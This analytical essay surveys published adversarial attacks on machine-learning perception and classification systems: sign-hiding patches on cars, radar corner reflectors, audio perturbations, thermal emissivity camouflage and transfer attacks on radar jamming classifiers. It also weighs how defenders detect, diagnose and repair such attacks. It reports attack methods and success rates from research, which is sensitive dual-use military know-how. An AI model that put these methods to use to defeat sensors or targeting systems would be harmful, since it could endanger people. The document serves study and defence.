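The best test of physical attacks on products already in use was done on civilian cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four recent car models whose cameras read signs for the driver. They reproduced three published attacks, built each one using two surrogate models, and stuck the patterns on stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs. They drove each car past the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons.

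Only 2 of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car (6.7 per cent) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent. Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. Every other combination failed in all three. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had earlier reported consistent success against one commercial system, but that is evidently weak evidence that such attacks will work on others.

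Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack can hide a sign from such a car only if it works at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If a pattern has a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign on each of ten stretches of road, and those chances are independent, it has only a 35 per cent chance of hiding the sign on all ten. When the researchers rescored published attacks this way, some that had appeared 50 to 90 per cent effective fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

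However, memory can't explain most of the attacks' failures on the parking structure. All six attacks on the one car that didn't remember stop signs failed, and the car that two attacks defeated did remember them. Poor transfer between models seems the more likely cause.

Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs, because the car needs to see one only once. A fake that works 10 per cent of the time in each of the ten stretches succeeds at least once 65 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide objects and left decoys for later work, so their reassuring conclusion does not apply to them.

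### Reflectors and altered voices

A *corner reflector* is a three-faced metal shape that sends radar waves straight back. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, a hundred times that of the aircraft in the earlier jamming example. RAND's radar trial took place on a computer. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, then added simulated reflections.

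They scored the detector by mean average precision, which measures how well it both finds vehicles and names them correctly. The score was 57 per cent on ordinary pictures and 32 per cent with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After retraining on pictures with centred reflectors, the detector scored 56 per cent on such pictures.

Retraining took little effort and repaired the detector nearly completely, but it covers only one known attack. The researchers did not report whether moving the reflector to a vehicle's edge would defeat the retrained detector. They expect that large enough reflectors could hide a scene entirely. Retraining would not fix that, because the information would be missing from the radar image. Reflectors also attract attention, since a bright spot in a radar image is usually something man-made.

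For the listening equipment, they altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and measured how often a network identified the speaker.

| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Tailored adversarial attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The tailored attack was built to fool transcription software, and it does this very well. Zhang and colleagues used it to make such software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", with no audible difference. They then tried it on speaker identification, where it was far less effective than a crude change to the sampling rate, the number of times per second that a recorder measures the sound. Reducing that rate by just 10 per cent badly degraded identification, although a listener would not notice. The comparison is unfair because the tailored attack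 was not designed for speaker identification.

All the scores in the table come from altered files. When the researchers played a doctored recording into a microphone and sent it by radio, noise ruined the attack. The noise also ruined transcription of unaltered recordings, so the failure reflects the software's weakness as much as the attack's. The researchers cite another method, FAKEBOB, that succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time through the air, though such experiments are usually done in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone.

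The crude changes are also easier to notice and repair. In a statistical plot, recordings with static, low volume or a low sampling rate formed separate groups, while those with the tailored attack were much harder to distinguish. A defender can train the network on many sampling rates. An enemy might still prefer the crude method because it requires almost no resources and no knowledge of the network.

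### Thermal cameras and changing patterns

A thermal camera records the heat that objects radiate, so printed colours have little effect on it. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that attackers cannot simply rebuild visible-texture attacks from hot or cold materials. They can instead vary *emissivity*, how efficiently a surface radiates heat. Aluminium foil has a low emissivity, so it looks cold even on a warm body.

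Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put patches of foil and insulating tape on people and filmed them, mostly from 2 to 8 metres away. Their study, *AdvDyn*, came mostly from China's National University of Defense Technology. The table shows how often each pattern hid the wearer from a detector.

| Pattern designed for | Indoors | Field | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 94% | 82% | 53% |
| Fields | 93% | 91% | 31% |
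| Towns | 94% | 69% | 80% |

A pattern designed for the wearer's surroundings works better than the general one, but one designed for a different background works much worse. The choice between spot and barrage jamming involves the same trade-off. The team built a panel of 24 tiles whose emissivity changes with a small voltage, so that the wearer can switch patterns. The panel hid people 82 per cent of the time in fields and 56 per cent of the time in towns, less often than the foil did. The team has left automatic sensing of the background to future work.

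The detector matters as much as the background. In digital tests, a pattern designed to fool YOLOv5, a popular detector, hid people from it 81 per cent of the time, but hid them from the newer YOLOv8 only 24 per cent of the time.

Other recent results need to be read with similar care. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that its patterned clothing evaded detection more than 90 per cent of the time from most angles. *VFACamou* (2026), which designs camouflage against drones, states that most studies are limited to flat images and that people can easily spot many of the patterns. The "real-world" tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at 1:24 scale.

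### Combining different sensors

Zhang and colleagues recommended *sensor fusion*, which combines evidence from different kinds of sensor, at a time when each attack worked on only one kind. They also suggested enlarging and shrinking each picture and running a separate detector at each scale, since a patch is unlikely to work at all of them.

How the system combines evidence matters. In the Uber accident, the software discarded an object's history whenever its classification changed. The pedestrian's classification changed at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact, and each time the software treated her as a new object, so it never identified that she was crossing the car's path. An attack could exploit the same design just by making the labels keep changing.

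Fusion can also let false data from one sensor outweigh data from the others. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on thermal sensing, describes one that manipulates heat in the scene to exploit a thermal camera's internal processing. It reduced pedestrian detection by roughly 50 per cent with the thermal camera alone and by 45 per cent when the system combined thermal and colour images. At night the colour camera captures little, so a simple system relies on the thermal camera even when its image is false.

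Attackers have also begun to target two sensors together. *MEC-Patch* (2026) chooses among industrial materials with known colour and emissivity to fool visible and thermal detectors with the same patch. RAND's assumption is therefore out of date for these two sensors, which both detect an object's surface. The assumption is more reliable for a camera paired with a radar.

### SABER and the war in Ukraine

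DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, is trying to find out how such attacks work in battlefield conditions through its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme description, *SABER*, states that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks remain largely unknown. The programme aims to build a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

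DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that it would start with nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, followed by nine months with drones. Bastian thinks researchers have concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May a two-year contract that includes field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

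The war in Ukraine should provide evidence too, but little has been published. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025, for the Institute for the Study of War) reports that both sides have increasingly worked on machine-vision drones since at least mid-2023. One attraction is that they could keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. Pictures from 2023 showed Russian aircraft with tyres on their wings. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the chief technology officer of US Central Command later cited the tyres as a "classic unclassified example" of concealment from computer vision.

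In late May 2026, photographs of Russian trucks painted with zebra stripes appeared. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian military blogger who said the paint was meant to confuse the guidance of enemy drones. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, says only that the paint "appears designed" to do this. SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026) says it is unclear whether the stripes offer any protection. None of these reports compares how often drones find painted and unpainted trucks.

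Nothing suggests that anyone calculated the stripes from a model's gradients. Todd Humphreys explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that they make a truck look unlike the pictures a classifier learned from. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, until developers retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. If that is right, the stripes resemble RAND's corner reflectors in being crude, cheap and easy to counter once the defender notices them. The stripes are also easy to notice, and a human drone pilot can ignore them.

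### Physics or a time lag

This evidence may mean that physics limits physical attacks as it limits jamming, which would make the contest more like electronic warfare. Or it may mean only that physical attacks are behind digital ones and will catch up.

Physics permanently limits these attacks, because a pattern can only use detail that the camera records. A patch therefore works best up close, whereas a jammer stops hiding a target once the radar is within burn-through range. In both cases an engineer can calculate how much of the attacker's signal reaches the sensor.

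But calculating burn-through range also requires *k*, the lowest ratio of jamming to echo that still hides the target. The equivalent for a patch is the smallest number of pixels that still fools the detector. Researchers have to measure this number because nobody can derive it from the detector's design, and it can change whenever developers retrain or replace the detector. The sharp difference between YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 suggests that this change can be large. Physical attacks on learned systems therefore involve both engineered and learned failure modes.

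The case for a time lag is strongest at close range, where thermal patches and patterned clothing now work most of the time in favourable tests. It is weak for hiding vehicles from aircraft. RAND's patches failed above about 30 metres, and the field results at 40 and 60 metres may be just as old as RAND's, so they don't show that the range is growing. Measuring a lag would require repeating one field trial over several years, at the same distances and with up-to-date detectors, and nobody seems to have done this. For now, a defender who can watch from far away, change altitude and add a radar has a real advantage over an attacker with a printed pattern, but much less of one over an attacker who can alter the data after the sensor records it.

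## Radars that contain learned classifiers

A radar is a useful check on a camera because a printed pattern that fools the camera doesn't affect the radar. The check is weaker if the radar also depends on a neural network. Engineers are now building neural networks into radars, jammers and warning receivers, so one machine can have both engineered and learned failure modes.

### Cognitive electronic warfare

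A warning receiver may fail to identify a signal that is missing from its threat library. *Cognitive electronic warfare* uses machine learning to recognise such signals and choose a response during the mission. Vedula and colleagues recommended it as a way for aircraft to reprogram themselves in flight. A cognitive system typically works as follows:

1. An antenna and receiver, both designed from physics, turn radio waves into a stream of numbers.
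2. A network identifies the type of radar or jamming that produced the signal.
3. Software chooses a response, such as a jamming technique or a change of frequency.
4. The system compares the effect of the response with what it expected and adjusts its later choices.

Haigh, who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, treats step 4 as essential in the slides *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026). By that standard, a radar is not fully cognitive if developers train its network once and then leave it unchanged. Haigh argues that radio systems need to learn in use because surprises are normal in this field, and a crew facing an unfamiliar radar mode may be killed before observing it several times.

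Deep networks learn poorly from a single example, so Haigh suggests training a large network before the mission, freezing it, and retraining only a small final classifier in flight. That classifier can also use measurements that engineers chose, such as pulse length. Brookings' *AI in the aether* observes that people have put enormous effort into designing the signal processing in existing systems. A network is usually added to these systems as one component among many.

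### What is known to be in service

American research on these systems goes back at least to 2010. In that year, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025), DARPA began a programme called BLADE to build a jammer that could learn to jam unfamiliar radio links and assess whether the jamming had worked. In 2012 DARPA started a similar programme against radars that can be reprogrammed in software.

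Machine learning has been slow to enter service in electronic warfare. The War Zone's *Air Force Wants To Give Its F-15s Game-Changing Cognitive Electronic Warfare Capabilities* reported that in March 2021 the US Air Force was looking for machine-learning functions for the F-15 that it could field within two years. In May 2023 the Air Force tried cognitive functions of EPAWSS, the aircraft's new electronic warfare system, at an exercise in Alaska. But C4ISRNET (2024) reported the following spring that BAE Systems, which makes EPAWSS, was still working on improvements that use AI.

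EPAWSS has reached its first operational units. It relies on mission data files that specialists prepare from intelligence on enemy radars, as DVIDS's *Crows drive EPAWSS readiness in USAFE* describes. Public accounts don't establish whether aircraft in service also use learned functions.

In December 2025, Military & Aerospace Electronics wrote that some cognitive tools had reached testing but that full operational use "has not happened yet". The Air Force requested $44.3 million for a new cognitive warfare programme in the 2026 budget. It aims to make this a formal acquisition programme by 2028, according to HigherGov's *Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare*. In July 2026, *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first autonomous DiSCO EW drone flight* (Singsit, 2026) reported the first live flight trial of another system. Secret programmes may be further along, but the public record consists mostly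 of research and trials.

Even the conventional parts are hard to test realistically. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, found EPAWSS effective under trial conditions but described its performance in modern combat environments as unknown, because the military cannot reproduce those environments. In its report for 2025, DOT&E still listed electronic warfare among the areas with gaps in test capability. Calculations can partly replace missing trials of a receiver, but engineers have no comparable way to predict how a network will respond to signals it has never received.

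### Attacks on radio and radar classifiers, 2022 to 2024

Guesmi and Alouani (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, attacked a network that recognises obstacles from the echoes of a short-range radar. They recorded echoes from cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams on a university campus, and their network identified 99.3 per cent of the test signals correctly. With full knowledge of the network, they used two standard gradient attacks to make it misclassify up to 98 per cent of the signals.

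Those attacks assumed that the attacker's noise would arrive exactly in step with the echo. When Guesmi and Alouani shifted the noise slightly in time, the success rate fell sharply, and the weaker attacks stopped working. The noise also contained frequencies outside the range of the radar's echoes, which an ordinary filter can remove. The researchers then designed noise that stayed within that range and worked at many delays. Adversarial training reduced its effect but did not eliminate it.

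A radar can also be the attacker. In *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) slightly altered radar signals so that an enemy receiver would misidentify their type. They contrast this with suppression jamming, which is obvious to the victim. On average, their attacks succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time against networks they had not used in designing the attacks.

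That figure calls for some caution because the study used only three types of simulated signal, and many of its attack success rates are almost exactly two-thirds. If the three types were equally common in the test, a network that gave every altered signal the same label would be wrong two-thirds of the time. Some of the networks may therefore have stopped distinguishing the signals, and a defender would notice that sooner than an occasional wrong label.

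*Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence for networks that identify a signal's modulation, the way it carries information. The defence passes the numbers from the network's last layer to a simpler classifier and rejects the signal if no class scores highly enough. The researchers also trained the network on noisy signals and taught it to be less confident. They estimate that this training made the smallest change that could cause an error about 48 per cent larger. Because power grows with the square of a signal's strength, the attacker would need about twice as much power.

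The defence also made the system reject 10 per cent of the ordinary signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. The researchers adapted their test attack to the defence but tried only one method, which takes a single gradient step. Stronger attacks have broken many defences for image classifiers that passed similar tests, so the result is only weak evidence that this defence would withstand them.

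### Misleading the network without spoiling the jamming

Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), at China's National University of Defense Technology, combine an attack on a network with ordinary deception jamming in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*. They consider a radar that uses a network to identify the type of jamming it faces. The jammer makes small changes to its own signal so that the network picks the wrong type. The altered signal must still produce convincing false echoes, or the jammer gains little.

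The false echoes have to pass through the radar's *matched filter*. The simulated radar sends a pulse that lasts 20 microseconds and sweeps across 10 megahertz. A pulse that long covers 3 kilometres of range, so echoes from aircraft closer together than that overlap. To separate them, the filter slides a stored copy of the pulse along the received signal, multiplies the two at each position and adds up the products:

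y(n) = Σ x(k)·s*(k − n)

Here x is the received signal, s is the transmitted pulse and n is the position of the copy. The asterisk means the filter reverses the phase of the copy, so an echo that lines up with the copy adds up fully. This produces a peak about 0.1 microseconds wide, which corresponds to 15 metres.

Because the filter only multiplies and adds, its designer can calculate the largest effect that signal changes of a given size could have, without testing them. Suppose the pulse consists of 200 samples of size 1, a false echo has the same strength, and the attacker may change each sample by up to 0.05. The false echo produces a peak of 200. The changes can raise or lower that peak by at most 200 × 0.05 = 10, or 5 per cent, and only if they all line up with the pulse. Changes unrelated to the pulse typically contribute only about 0.05 × √200 = 0.7.

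The same arithmetic makes a linear classifier vulnerable. But the filter's weights are the pulse itself, so only a copy of the pulse adds up fully. A network's weights come from training, and the network may respond strongly to a pattern that produces little output from the filter, which is the difference the attack exploits.

After the filter, a detector keeps the rate of false alarms constant. It declares a target only where the power exceeds the average of the surroundings by a fixed factor, so the threshold rises with the noise. With ordinary receiver noise and a well-measured average, a factor of 13.8 gives about one false alarm in a million positions.

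Xing and colleagues checked the filter's output for one type of jamming, which creates several false targets at once. Altering the signal did not change the height of the highest peak, but it raised the average level away from the peaks by 5.8 dB, a factor of 3.8. With a fixed threshold, a similar rise in the radar's noise would increase false alarms from one in a million positions to about one in 37. An adaptive threshold would prevent this, which supports their claim that the rise is tolerable, though they did not run a detector. A radar that also monitored the average level might detect the change, depending on how strong the jamming is compared with the receiver's own noise.

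### How well the attack transferred

The researchers simulated ten types of jamming and used nine networks, which identified at least 98 per cent of the unaltered signals. Four were convolutional networks, which build their answer from short stretches of the signal. Three were recurrent networks, which process the signal in order and keep a memory of earlier parts. The other two were transformers, which compare distant parts of the signal directly. The attacker used each network in turn as a surrogate for the other eight and had no access to the target network's internals.

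The attack uses expectation over transformation, averaging over simulated delays, phase shifts and noise. It also treats parts of the signal separately, so that its changes depend less on how any one network connects them. Across all 72 pairs, it succeeded 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57 per cent for the best earlier method. The table shows the average success rates between families.

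| Surrogate and target | Basic repeated method | Best earlier method | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to recurrent | 47% | 63% | 77% |
| Convolutional to transformer | 20% | 34% | 53% |
| Recurrent to convolutional | 44% | 59% | 60% |
| Recurrent to transformer | 27% | 37% | 43% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 46% | 51% | 67% |
| Transformer to recurrent | 55% | 60% | 71% |

Choosing an unusual type of network only partly protects a defender from transferred attacks. The transformers resisted best, but they still failed more than half the time against attacks built on convolutional surrogates. The new attack's advantage over earlier ones was uneven, and it barely beat the best of them when transferred from recurrent to convolutional networks.

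These rates are high given that the attacker could alter each value by at most 2.5 per cent of its full range, slightly less than the usual 8/255 for images. But any wrong answer counted as a success, and all nine networks appear to have learned from the same simulated collection. Shared training data helped attacks transfer between deepfake detectors, and may have done so here. An enemy's radar could use different pulses and real recordings the attacker has never seen, so the attacker would probably succeed less than 67 per cent of the time.

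Xing and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation, partly because real recordings of radar engagements are secret. Their model leaves out Doppler effects and reflections from terrain. Preparing one altered signal took about 0.8 seconds, or 40,000 times the length of the radar's pulse. A jammer could prepare changes in advance for a predictable pulse, but this would be much harder against a radar that varies its pulses.

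### Which failures have a traceable cause

One incident can involve engineered and learned failures in sequence. Suppose a jammer sends false echoes, the network labels them as noise, and the radar responds by hopping between frequencies. Hopping does little against a jammer that repeats the radar's own pulses, so the false targets remain.

| What happened | Cause | What the designer can calculate beforehand |
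|---|---|---|
| False echoes appeared as targets | They match the transmitted pulse | How high their peaks will be |
| The network labelled them as noise | Weights that came from training | No general answer; tests find some examples |
| The radar hopped frequency | A rule that links this label to this response | That the response will follow |
| The false targets remained | A repeater copies the new frequency | That hopping will not remove them |

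An engineer investigating the incident can trace it to the wrong label and measure how sensitive the network was to each part of the signal. These measurements won't reveal a design decision that somebody could reverse, except perhaps the decision to use a network at all.

Before a radar enters service, its designer can calculate the consequences of a wrong label, but doesn't know how easily an enemy could cause one. In the worked example of noise jamming, hopping gave a burn-through range of 11 kilometres. If an attack made the network mistake that noise for deception, and the radar stopped hopping as a result, the range would drop to 1.1 kilometres.

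### Whether engineered stages can contain a learned one

A filter in front of the network limits what an attacker can send it. In Guesmi and Alouani's experiment, filtering stopped the standard attacks but not the one designed to pass through it. In Xing and colleagues' radar, the network reads the signal before the matched filter, so the filter doesn't protect it. Placing the network after the matched filter, which Xing and colleagues did not test, would weaken changes unrelated to the pulse. In the example with 200 samples, they would shrink from 5 per cent of the false echo's strength to about 0.35 per cent of its peak. But the filter might also remove details that the network needs to recognise other types of jamming, and an attacker who knew about the filter could account for it when calculating the changes.

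Protecting the data or the computer doesn't solve the problem either. In an interview reported in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), Haigh recommended diverse training data as the most effective protection against manipulation, but accepted that no system is foolproof. More varied data should help with unfamiliar signals, but image classifiers remain vulnerable even after training on hundreds of millions of pictures. Haigh also suggested homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. This could keep the radar's data secret, but the classifier would still process a misleading signal like any other.

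Limiting how the radar can respond to the network's label is more promising. If each of ten possible labels has a fixed response, the network can trigger at most ten responses. An engineer can work out how the radar would perform in all 100 combinations of these responses and the ten types of jamming. The worst result is the most damage a wrong label can cause, however the attacker produces it. If that is unacceptable, the engineer can change the rules, for instance by never letting the network switch off frequency hopping. The radar then loses some performance when the label is right.

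The radar can also check whether its response worked. If the network labels the jamming as noise spread across the whole band, the burn-through formula predicts how much hopping should help. If the radar hops and nothing improves, the label is probably wrong, and the radar can try something else. The radar can do this without knowing why the network failed, but the check takes time, and a missile may arrive before it is finished.

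These limits become harder to enforce as a system gains more freedom. Haigh estimates that a cognitive radio system has more than 1,000 adjustable settings per transceiver. If each had only two values, there would be about 10³⁰¹ combinations, too many to check one by one. A system that learns during the mission can also change which response it prefers, and an enemy might train it to prefer a bad response by pretending that the response works. Haigh therefore wants testers to validate the learning process instead of a finished model, and advises developers to move towards full cognition in small steps. If a radar uses a network only to choose among responses that its engineers have already analysed, it loses much of the promised adaptability, but the engineers can still calculate the worst effect of a wrong label.

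## Whether contests over machine learning are harder to manage

Contests over machine learning are probably harder to manage than electronic warfare, mainly because defenders can't test a repair as thoroughly. But a defender can often retrain a classifier against a known attack faster than engineers could change a radar. The table compares the two contests on the five tests.

| Test | Electronic warfare | Machine learning | Harder in machine learning? |
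|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Heavy noise is obvious, good deception is not | False alarms attract attention, hidden objects do not | Yes, for attacks that hide things |
| Diagnosing | Engineers may lack facts about the enemy's device | The owner can replay the error but may not know if anyone caused it | Partly |
| Repairing | Often weeks or months, but some repairs are general | Days to weeks for one attack, with no general repair known | Faster for one attack, harder for the weakness behind it |
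| Testing | Calculation reduces what trials have to cover | Trials cover only the attacks somebody tried | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Anticipating | Physics limits the enemy's options, but secrecy hides designs | Researchers publish the methods, but not the pattern an enemy will use | Somewhat |

### Noticing an attack

Attacks that cause false alarms are fairly easy to notice. In the scenario in Zhang and colleagues' RAND report, people review every important object the software finds. They will soon recognise decoys unless there are too many to review, and the defender can use pictures of the decoys to retrain the software. An attack that hides a vehicle is harder to notice because it leaves the reviewers nothing to look at.

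The RAND researchers accept that this puts the defender at a disadvantage. They call the time it takes to detect an attack "highly variable" because it depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people spot-check the software.

Suppose a fleet of drones sends back 10,000 pictures a day and an attack hides a vehicle in five of them. If analysts spot-check a random 1 per cent of the pictures, they have about a 5 per cent chance each day of seeing at least one of the five, and will take about 20 days on average to find the first. Checking 5 per cent reduces the average to between four and five days, but takes five times as much work.

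Good deception jamming is hard to notice too, but radar engineers know some physical signs of it, such as a target whose motion doesn't match its Doppler shift. Researchers have looked for similar signs in images altered by attacks, and attackers have learned to avoid most of them.

### Diagnosing the cause

If a system stores the pictures it classifies, its owner has an advantage that radar engineers often lacked. The owner can run the picture that caused an error through the same model as often as necessary, changing one part of the picture at a time. British engineers in early 1944 couldn't replay the loss of a bomber to find out which German device had found it.

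Replaying an error shows which part of the picture caused it, but not whether somebody put that part there on purpose. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports on a study that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, carried out with NATO's chief scientist. The study found that complex AI systems will have accidents of their own, which makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from a malfunction. A strange patch on a truck might be mud, a repair or an attack, and the classifier could make the same error in all three cases.

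Defenders must notice a weakness before they can fix it, as a case from computer security shows. Hoffman's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (CSET, 2021) describes how the security firm Skylight Cyber examined an antivirus product made by Cylance. The product's model had learned to associate certain strings of characters with harmless files. When the researchers added these strings to 384 malicious files, the product let 84 per cent of them through. Cylance disputed that the trick was universal, but said it fixed the flaw shortly after Skylight reported it. Diagnosis and repair were quick because the researchers explained the weakness, which an enemy would have kept secret.

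### Repairing the model

Zhang and colleagues estimate that once a defender has detected an attack, developing a software patch, another countermeasure or a change in tactics takes days to weeks. Distributing a software update then takes hours, and training people takes weeks. These are rough planning figures, but they suggest a faster response than in electronic warfare, where specialists said an urgent update for one known radar could take weeks or months. Meeting the US Air Force's newer target of three hours would remove much of that difference.

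Fast repair is less useful if detection is slow. In the drone example, a defender who needs 20 days to notice the attack, 10 to develop a response and one to distribute it is exposed for 31 days. Halving the development time would shorten this by 5 days, while rechecking 5 per cent of the pictures instead of 1 per cent would shorten it by about 16, because the defender would notice the attack sooner.

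The RAND researchers also argue that an attack can be used only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model on specific examples is easy. This is true of a particular pattern, but an attacker with a good surrogate can calculate another one quickly. Whether the attack can be repeated then depends on how hard it is to deliver the new pattern. An enemy who has to repaint a hundred trucks after every discovery can't keep doing so for long, while one who can alter data inside the defender's network can deliver a new pattern with little effort. RAND's argument is therefore much stronger for physical attacks than for digital ones.

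Hoffman notes that retraining a model to resist one set of deceptive inputs may also make it more susceptible to others. CSET wrote in December 2021 that hardening an antivirus model against deception makes it less accurate at detecting new malware. Repairs to radars have side effects too, as when monopulse opened the way to cross-eye jamming. But engineers eventually worked out the conditions under which cross-eye jamming succeeds, whereas developers have no comparable theory for identifying what retraining has weakened.

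### Testing the repair

Suppose a developer tests a retrained classifier on 300 attacked pictures and it gets all of them right. A classifier that fails on 1 per cent of such pictures would pass this test only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. This holds only if the enemy's attacks are like the ones in the test. An enemy will look for attacks that are different, and testing on more pictures of the same kind won't reveal them.

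Radar trials have the same statistical limit, but the engineer can also calculate how a repair should perform against jammers that nobody has flown. Certified defences allow similar calculations for a classifier, but only for small changes to the input or patches of a known size. This difference in how well defenders can predict a repair's performance is the clearest one between the two contests, and it makes the other tests harder as well. A defender who can't be sure a repair works will also struggle to decide when to trust the system again.

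Lohn suggests getting partly round the problem by making the whole system safe even when the model fails. In Lohn's example, a sticker makes a car's software read a stop sign as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. The car can still stop if its laser detects crossing traffic, if other cars are stopping, or if it has a rule against crossing a blind intersection at high speed. An engineer can test these safeguards by feeding the system a wrong label, without knowing what attack might cause it. The approach works well where a safe response exists, but it is less helpful for a drone that has to decide whether a vehicle is a tank, because ignoring a tank and attacking a bus are both serious mistakes.

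### Anticipating the next attack

Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers publish most new attacks on machine learning openly, which gives defenders a warning that radar engineers mostly lacked. They advise the US Department of Defense to keep a list of what each attack requires and to try the attacks itself. When they tried attacks themselves, they could not reproduce some of the published results and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

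A defender can learn from this literature which methods an enemy is likely to use, but not the particular pattern, which depends on the target model or on the enemy's surrogate. With foil, each side could calculate the exact dimensions of the strips in advance, although the Germans still weren't ready for Window.

### How the warnings have held up

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* in 2018. The paper advised armed forces to avoid machine learning wherever an enemy could influence the input, until researchers understood the attacks and could defend against them better. It also recommended keeping machine learning out of target selection and fire control.

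The technical basis for this advice still holds, since even the best hardened classifiers make many mistakes under attack. The public record contains little evidence of harm in the field, but this is only weak reassurance, because the victim of a successful attempt to hide something may have nothing to report.

Following EFF's advice literally would also prevent an armed force from using machine vision on drones, because an enemy can always influence what a drone's camera sees. Where jammers can cut a drone's radio link, giving up machine vision may mean replacing a drone that an enemy might fool with one that an enemy can certainly jam.

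In December 2020, Lohn judged that defenders "appear to be losing", but added that attackers had the edge "for the time being" and that defences could make attacks harder in some narrow cases. Later evidence from research benchmarks mostly supports Lohn, as attackers have kept breaking published defences and language models can now break some of them unaided. Field evidence is much less favourable to attackers, since attacks that worked in digital tests often failed against real drone cameras and cars. Defenders' losses on benchmarks therefore don't show that they are losing outside the laboratory.

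In 2025, the former CIA official who wrote in The Cipher Brief still called defences "woefully inadequate" and argued that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to protect against every possible attack. No defender can remove every flaw from a large network, but an attacker also has to find one, deliver an input that exploits it, and have some reason to believe that the input will work when used.

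### What the attacker doesn't know

Opacity also hinders attackers, because an attacker who can't inspect the target knows even less about it than its owner does. Most discussions treat opacity as the defender's problem, and Hoffman is one of the few to examine the attacker's side, under the heading "the attacker's predicament". Hoffman points out that an attack built on a substitute model may fail on the real one, and that probing the real one to find out may alert the defender.

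Repeated attempts can overcome this uncertainty in some settings. Hoffman cites Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike, who calculated that an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting past a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks. If the tries are independent, as the calculation assumes, the attacker would set off an average of 99 alarms before the first success. A criminal attacking a website may not mind the alarms, but an air force that needs to blind a sensor on the first night of a war can't try 99 times beforehand. Hoffman notes that fighting between autonomous weapons might give attackers fewer chances to probe.

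The attacker also has to worry that the defender will retrain the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has a 60 per cent chance of working today, and that each month there is a 30 per cent chance that the defender changes the model in a way that spoils it. After six months, the attack's chance of working is only about 7 per cent. Some attacks survive retraining, especially if the new model comes from the same pretrained network. But the attacker may not know that the model has changed, because a retrained classifier gives off no signal that can be detected from a distance, as a radar does when it changes frequency.

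As Lohn explains, continually retraining a model on new data gives an enemy the chance to poison that data by planting examples that teach the model something false. Freezing the model prevents this, but gives the enemy a target that does not change.

Kunertova advises NATO to "deter by ambiguity", which means exploiting attackers' uncertainty by concealing its most sensitive AI so that opponents can't explain how it works, while keeping it accountable to NATO itself. This secrecy may deter a cautious enemy without stopping a reckless one. In RAND's experiment with image classifiers, the least informed attacker still did most of the damage that a fully informed one did. Its main disadvantage would have been not knowing in advance how much damage it could do.

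### Caution or overconfidence

How far uncertainty restrains an attacker depends partly on how much the attacker would lose by failing. If the loss from failure would be three times the gain from success, the attack is worth trying only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of working. A surprise air raid that relies on blinding the enemy's sensors is probably of this kind. If the loss would be only a tenth of the gain, a 10 per cent chance is enough. Painting stripes on a truck is of this second kind, so uncertainty will do little to prevent it. Opacity should therefore discourage the most dangerous attacks more than the minor ones, provided that commanders know how uncertain they are.

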